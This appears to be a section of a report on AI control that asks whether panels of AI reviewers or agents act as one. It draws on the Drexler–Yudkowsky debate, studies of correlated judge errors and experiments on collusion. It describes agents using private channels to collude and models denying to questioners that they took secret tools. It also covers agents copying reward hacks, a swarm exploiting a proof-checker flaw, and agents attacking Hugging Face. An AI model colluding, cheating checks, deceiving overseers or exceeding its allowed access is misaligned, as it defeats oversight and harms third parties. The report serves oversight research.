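With one other reviewer, a reviewer will stay silent only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. With 19 others whom it has to judge separately, it has to be more than 96% sure of each, because 0.96¹⁹ is only 46%. This supports Drexler. But if it expects all the others to reach the same conclusion, it only has to be more than 50% sure that the conclusion is silence, however many others there are, which supports Yudkowsky. The game also has two equilibria, one in which everyone reports and one in which nobody does,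 and each reviewer's payoff is twice as high in the second.

David Dalrymple, who proposed the open agency architecture, a plan for building powerful AI out of many components, takes a position in between. He thinks careful design and a large ensemble can plausibly make collusion very unlikely. But he agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained contests between two systems, such as a debate, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more capable. The threshold in the example rises from 50% to 96% as the panel grows from two to twenty, which fits this view as long as the reviewers can't predict each other as a group.

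He also relies on search programs that use AI only to suggest where to look. A bad suggestion makes the program slower but can't make it accept a wrong answer, because the program checks the result against fixed rules. Collusion between the AI components can therefore do little harm.

Drexler and Yudkowsky agree on a good deal about the general claim. Yudkowsky grants that some possible set of twenty superintelligent systems would include one that betrayed the rest, and that developers might build weaker systems that fail to cooperate. But he doubts that present training methods can produce such a set, or that the weaker systems could do anything important enough to stop someone else from building stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answers that systems with limited tasks could excel at engineering, planning and adversarial testing, and could help people build strong defences first.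 They therefore disagree largely about what safely arranged systems can achieve and how soon, which game theory can't settle.

They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Drexler cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof either way. He sees a further danger in the proposal, because AI systems that police each other have to reason about deception and other minds. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds.

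AI control deals mostly with systems much closer to present ones, and Yudkowsky himself says his argument is weaker for these. For an overseer of such systems, it is useful to know how often the reviewers behave like a single reviewer, for whatever reason.

### Twenty reviewers in numbers

Suppose that each of 20 reviewers reports a given violation with probability 0.1, and that a single report is enough to stop it (own example). Each stays silent with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all 20 stay silent with probability

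0.9²⁰ = 12%.

Now suppose that half the time the reviewers act as one, so a single random draw decides for all of them. In those cases they all stay silent with probability 0.9. In the other half they decide independently, as before. The total is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 51%.

For *n* reviewers who act as one with probability *h*, the chance of silence is

0.9*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.9ⁿ.

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. The first term doesn't contain *n*, so no number of reviewers can bring the chance of silence below 0.9*h*, which is 45% in the example.

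| Reviewers | Silence if independent | Silence if they act as one half the time | Silence if they always act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 46% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 45% | 90% |

Doubling the panel from 20 to 40 reviewers cuts the chance that a violation goes unreported by nearly nine-tenths if the reviewers are independent, but by only about a tenth if they act as a single reviewer half the time. In the second case, the overseer could get the same benefit by adding one reviewer that never joins the others. That reviewer also reports only 10% of violations, but it does so whether or not the others act together, so it lowers the chance that a violation goes unreported from 51% to 46%. This is the best argument for Drexler's emphasis on variety over numbers.

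An overseer that looks at each reviewer separately will not notice the problem, because every reviewer reports 10% of violations in all three columns. To see how often the reviewers act together, the overseer has to compare their reports on the same violations.

How much the common behaviour matters also depends on what the policy has to lose. With the payoffs from the first inspection game, a policy would violate only if its chance of escape was above 90%, so either panel of 20 would deter it. If it stood to lose only as much as it could gain, the threshold would be 50%. The independent panel would still deter it, but the panel whose reviewers all act alike half the time would not, because the chance of escape would be one percentage point above the threshold (own calculation).

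Large panels also reduce usefulness. If each of 20 independent reviewers wrongly flags 2% of honest work, together they flag 33% of it. Requiring two reports before the overseer acts reduces that to 6%, but raises the share of violations that get through from 12% to 39% (own calculation).

A participant in the exchange with Drexler made the related objection that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter can more easily find enough supporters for a coup in a large one. The objection is right about plots that need only enough members, not all of them. Adding an agent that can do damage itself gives such a plot another possible recruit, whereas exposure becomes more likely with each added reviewer that can only report. Drexler's second condition covers this, but meeting it requires the overseer to give the additional systems very little power beyond reporting.

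### Different models make the same mistakes

The reviewers in the example might act as one because they have the same aims or the same weaknesses. Researchers have measured shared weaknesses in some detail, mostly in experiments that use language models as "judges" to mark the work of other models.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and independent human guessers would probably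 also match more often than that.

Buying models from different companies helps only a little. After controlling for other differences, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

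Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 (my own numbers). The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate bands had higher similarity.

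They also had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). A monitor could therefore pass a policy's flawed work without colluding, because it makes the same mistake.

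Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of such judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

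independent judges. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is 2.2. As *k* grows, it approaches 1/φ, so no number of further judges of the same kind could bring the panel above 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of 1,000 items, where independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Its best single member scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicted fewer than one.

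Some of those items were ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people isn't always right. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Newer models seem no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, chose correctly only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Mistakes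 in the benchmark may explain part of the difference, since a mislabelled question counts against every model that answers it correctly.

The correlation between a leading model's mistakes and a small model's was only 0.07, which is encouraging for the last section's pairing of a strong monitor with an older, weaker model. That example assumed independent mistakes, and a correlation of 0.07 would lower the pair's safety with an honest monitor only from 94% to 93% (own calculation). But more independent evidence did not always improve decisions. Six leading models and five small ones were together worth 3.8 independent judges, and their majority vote was 91.5% accurate, while the three leading models above reached 93.3% alone.

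These studies show that an overseer can't get much variety by only using models from several suppliers. They bear less on Drexler's other conditions, because the judges in each study had the same role and the same material, whereas he would also give reviewers different information, different tasks and conflicting objectives. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference in either Kohli's or Hossain and colleagues' experiments, but giving one reviewer the test results and another the design documents is a much larger change.

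### Shared error and collusion need different remedies

A judge that makes a mistake on a benchmark has no reason to hide anything, so none of these results is evidence of collusion. In a count of missed violations, however, the two can look exactly alike. Suppose that half of all violations fall into a blind spot that all 20 reviewers share, and each reviewer notices the other half with probability 0.2. Each still reports 10% of violations overall. The chance that nobody reports is

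0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ = 51%,

the same as for reviewers who act as one half the time (own example).

The correlation between the reviewers, though, is 0.5 when they act in unison half the time and only 0.11 when they share the blind spot. By Kohli's formula, the first panel is worth 1.9 independent reviewers and the second 6.4, although both panels miss violations equally often. An overseer that cares about violations everyone misses should therefore count those directly instead of relying on the average correlation. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

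If the reviewers share a blind spot, rewards for reporting don't help, because the reviewers don't know what they have missed. The overseer has to either add a reviewer that works differently, such as a human expert, an automated test or a model with another kind of training, or train the existing reviewers on examples they missed. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers, which the overseer can use to find common mistakes and choose a voting rule. Their procedure for choosing a rule picked a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets they tried, so the procedure's practical benefit is still unclear.

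If the reviewers see the violation and keep quiet, training them to spot flaws better won't help. The overseer instead has to make silence less attractive or harder to coordinate, by rewarding reports, closing channels, hiding who else is reviewing, or adding a reviewer with different aims. A model from another company may help with only one of the two problems, missed flaws and deliberate silence. It could have the same blind spot but no incentive to protect the policy, or it could notice different flaws and still choose not to report them.

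Planted flaws can help distinguish reviewers that lack skill from reviewers that are holding back. Reviewers that catch 90% of planted flaws but only 40% of comparable real ones found by human experts probably see more than they report, unless the planted flaws were easier to find. A low score on planted flaws is harder to interpret, because the reviewers could either lack the skill or be holding back.

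The number of reviewers who report the same violation is another clue. In the two examples above, all 20 reviewers report together on 5% of violations if they act in unison half the time, but practically never if they share a blind spot. In the blind-spot case, a violation outside the blind spot draws about four reports on average. To use this clue, the overseer needs a fair number of violations confirmed by other means, which may take a long time to collect where violations are rare.

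## Do AI systems coordinate? Experiments and two large groups of agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often a panel of reviewers acts as one in real systems. Some experiments test ability, meaning whether AI systems can coordinate when they have a reason to. Others test inclination, meaning whether they coordinate against somebody without being told to. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent that colludes on instruction has shown only the ability to do so.

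### Choosing alike without messages

Two people who want to meet but can't talk may still find each other if one café is much better known than the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models to see whether they could use focal points.

They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One instruction simply asked players to pick an answer, another to guess what a random partner would pick, and a third to coordinate with that partner. The coordination index is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *n* players answer and *n*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, it equals

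the sum over all options of *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

For example, if seven of ten players choose one option and three choose another, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or 53% (own example).

When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to guess or coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured centrally placed options while people also used other cues. This suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from being alike rather than from thinking about a partner. Models from the same family also matched more often than mixed groups, because their answers varied less.

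More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often ended by choosing the first option in a shuffled list. Prompting models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and with that hint they matched or beat the human results.

Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against students' recorded choices, GPT-oss-120B and the smaller GPT-oss-20B each earned about 28.5 points on average. But the student's side earned 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one, so the larger model was better at avoiding disputes that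 hurt its partner.

These experiments test the models' ability to coordinate, since the games were harmless and had no overseer to work against. They also compare repeated runs of a few models with answers from different people, which gives the models an advantage when the aim is to match.

Focal points are less useful to a red team than a shared coin because an overseer can learn a predictable habit, as in the two-file game. Two copies that each choose file A with probability 90% succeed 41% of the time against an overseer that checks at random, but only 1% of the time against one that knows their habit and always checks A (own example).

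### Two agents with a private channel

Colosseum, the test that the opening section mentioned, measures inclination by how much a group loses. Let *F* be the score that the whole group is supposed to maximise, *x*\* the group's choices in normal operation and *x* its choices when some members may be colluding. The loss, or regret, is

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*).

Nakamura and colleagues also compare the suspected pair's own regret with that of the other agents. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have gained by changing only its own choice. If each member of the pair could have gained 2 more points and each of the other agents 6 more, the pair has an advantage of 4 (own example).

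The agents had cooperative tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. In the main experiment, two of them received a private channel, and the prompt did not suggest using it against the others. For comparison, a second version of the prompt told the pair to maximise their own joint reward. Another language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

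| Change from the same task without a private channel | No prompt to collude | Prompt to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, but their statistical tests show a clear increase only in collusive talk. The score for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points on average, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no change in what the agents did. Even if the channel had no effect, the pair's advantage would rise in about half of the models by chance.

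Some of that talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In one private message, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work, which an overseer would presumably welcome. The private channel also gave the pair an extra chance to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did change its behaviour. When the researchers extended its test from 10 to 50 paired comparisons, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by an average of 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat the finding as exploratory because they chose this model for its large first result.

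Even when prompted to collude, agents often planned to do so but then chose ordinary actions. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. An overseer who can make only a few checks could therefore concentrate them on agents that control something the others need.

### Offers of an unfair advantage

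An agent can also decide whether to acquire the means to collude. In a four-player bluffing game, Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents a secret tool, either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints for both partners. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but both accepted some once the description no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time.

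The set-up encouraged agents to accept, because the game rewards deception, the prompt told them to maximise their survival and points, and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer. Without the instruction to maximise, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, though it still always accepted the channel. Without the reference to the designer, it accepted the channel 52% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%. An agent may also accept a neutrally described channel because it sees nothing wrong with it. The experiment shows that many models don't refuse an unfair advantage by default, but not that they would look for one.

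Requiring the partner's consent was an effective safeguard. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but it made 97% of its alliance offers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always declined. Only the other 3% led to an alliance. This is a small example of Drexler's condition that a single refusal should be enough to ruin a plot.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, play with the tools. Only the next player in this game may challenge a bluff, so that player acts roughly as a monitor. Once two players had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. No one had told them to make that promise in the channel condition, although the hints in the other condition did recommend it.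 The models gained directly from staying silent, as Tirole's supervisor does.

### Agents that know someone is watching

In a later experiment, Zeng and Rudzicz told four newer models that an external evaluator either could or could not inspect their decision about the tool. The table shows how often each model accepted the private channel.

| | Unfair offer, no mention of an evaluator | Unfair, evaluator can see | Unfair, evaluator cannot see | Neutral offer, no mention of an evaluator | Neutral, evaluator can see | Neutral, evaluator cannot see |
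|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 20% | 64% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

A player that feared detection would refuse when the evaluator could see its choice and accept otherwise. Claude Opus 5 came closest to this pattern, but its results varied widely between versions of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could see nothing, so it may have responded to the topic of evaluation rather than to its chance of being caught.

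The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. The agents almost always told the truth when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could see only their answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials are poor evidence that it was trying to hide collusion. The OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not fair ones. An overseer should check its own records before relying on an agent's account.

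*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a test in which firms run by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each set a price in a market. The firms tended to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, even when the prompt told them not to collude. Telling them they were being monitored reduced collusion only marginally, and in one case collusion increased.

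One explanation, based on the inspection game, is that the firms faced no penalty for ignoring the warning. In the earlier market experiment, fines reduced collusion but a written ban did not. These pricing agents were also, in a sense, invited to collude, because their task was to make a profit and high prices are profitable.

Threats have mixed effects too. Zeng and Rudzicz added a warning of possible penalties to the offer that raised ethical concerns. Llama-3-8B's acceptance of the channel fell from 95% to 51%, but Mixtral-8×7B, which had refused the hints on ethical grounds alone, accepted them 52% of the time after the warning. Similarly, some models in the purchasing experiment obeyed a plain rule but broke it once the prompt mentioned a fine.

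### How cheating spreads

An agent that wouldn't start a violation might still copy one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

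Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

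Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found signs of both. Changing the label from "accepted" to "rejected" made copying much rarer, but most agents still copied the rejected version. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. An overseer that catches a violation should therefore also hide it from other agents.

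A sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted prompted the first cheats, although the same instructions prohibited cheating. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without an example to follow, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given the sentence.

When agents imitate each other's cheating, larger groups are riskier. Suppose each agent independently starts to cheat with probability 4%, and a single accepted cheat leads nearly everyone to follow. The chance that at least one agent starts is 15% in a team of 4, 48% in a team of 16 and 98% in a team of 100 (own example). On Drexler's panel, by contrast, reviewers can only report, so adding reviewers makes exposure more likely.

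Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the three rounds after the first agents reacted to it, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents planted in the network posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%.

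Cheating did not always spread, however. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### One hundred agents proving theorems

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., Google DeepMind, September 2026), both cheating and opposition to it began without the researchers planting an example. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to solve in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a public forum, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers instructed them to collaborate and not to cheat.

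After the agents correctly solved 37 problems, one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Over about 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to claim solutions to the other 34 (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). The library displayed every accepted submission, so the method spread automatically, and some agents also shared it in private messages.

According to press accounts, 9% of the agents cheated from the start and another 5% joined in after first following the rules. Another 24% reported the cheating or warned others, and 62% never learned of it. So among the 38% that knew, more objected (24% of all agents) than cheated (14%).

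All 100 agents had the same parameters, yet they took opposite sides. By the coordination index, two agents chosen at random from the 38 that knew of the flaw were on the same side 52% of the time (own calculation), compared with 50% for two coin tosses. What each agent had seen and done before it learned of the flaw apparently mattered a great deal. An overseer therefore can't assume that copies of one model will always behave as a single player, whether that behavior is good or bad.

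The objectors still failed to stop the cheating. One refused to work until the researchers had restored the system's integrity, and another left after filing a report. Some proposed better checks, or argued for taking credit away from cheats and reopening the problems. But the agents couldn't remove a false proof, and nobody was reading their reports as they came in. In Drexler's terms, a single refusal can't ruin a plot if no one acts on it. Kumari describes this as a gap between detecting bad behaviour and enforcing the rules.

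The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that this was a case study and not a benchmark. The 100 agents influenced each other in a single reported simulation, so an overseer can't use the percentages to estimate how often another group would divide the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The other large group consisted of agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from each other. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

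METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score their work, more than to steal the answers. According to Zeng and Rudzicz, OpenAI's own report similarly attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that pursued misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

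According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents also reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it. The foundation thinks this helped the behaviour spread, but says it is unclear how strong the effect was. Agents in Vaid's experiments used the same kind of reasoning, often citing the fact that a teammate's cheat had been accepted as a reason to copy it.

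About 500 agents never joined, and the count alone doesn't show whether they objected, had other work or didn't know about it. The agents that did join rarely tried to hide what they were doing from people, so the incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise on a large scale but weak evidence that they would do so secretly.

### A team or a crowd

Agents in both groups broke rules, seemingly to succeed at a task. Neither group closely resembles the red team of AI control, whose members aim to harm the overseer's interests. The two groups differ in whether one agent's success came at another's expense.

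The theorem provers were competing, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the paper as attributing the spread of cheating to competitive pressure after some early reluctance. A small game shows how that could work (own example). Two agents race to solve a problem worth 1. If both are honest or both cheat, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cheats, it wins. Cheating also lowers an agent's payoff by *k*, which represents its dislike of breaking the rule. With *k* = 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows.

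| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Agent 1 cheats | 0.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, with cheating in place of defection. The dilemma holds whenever *k* is below 1/2, and an agent with a higher *k* stays honest even if it loses every race. Mixed aims of this kind fit the DeepMind group much better than a single team payoff does. But some agents shared the method in private messages, which a purely competitive agent would not have done. They may have shared it because they were instructed to collaborate.

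The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to a team. They would all benefit from knowing how the test scored their work, and an agent would lose nothing by sharing that knowledge. Their interests therefore coincided, which is all the team model requires, although each agent may have cared only about its own result. They could also exchange messages, which is the third and strongest degree of coordination. The team model would still have overestimated the group, because it assumes that every member takes part.

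Treating the agents as isolated would have been the more serious mistake for an overseer. In the earlier example, ten agents must all choose the same file. They succeed 0.1% of the time if they choose separately and at least 50% of the time if they can talk. If there is a 5% chance that they have found a way to talk, the overall risk is about 2.6%, and about 96% of it comes from the case in which they can talk (own calculation). Making it even harder for the agents to match their choices without talking would hardly reduce this risk.

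Inspecting each agent's work separately may not be enough either. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that this catches coordinated groups less often. An overseer that reads the agents' messages and compares their actions is more likely to notice a group, particularly one that makes little effort to hide.
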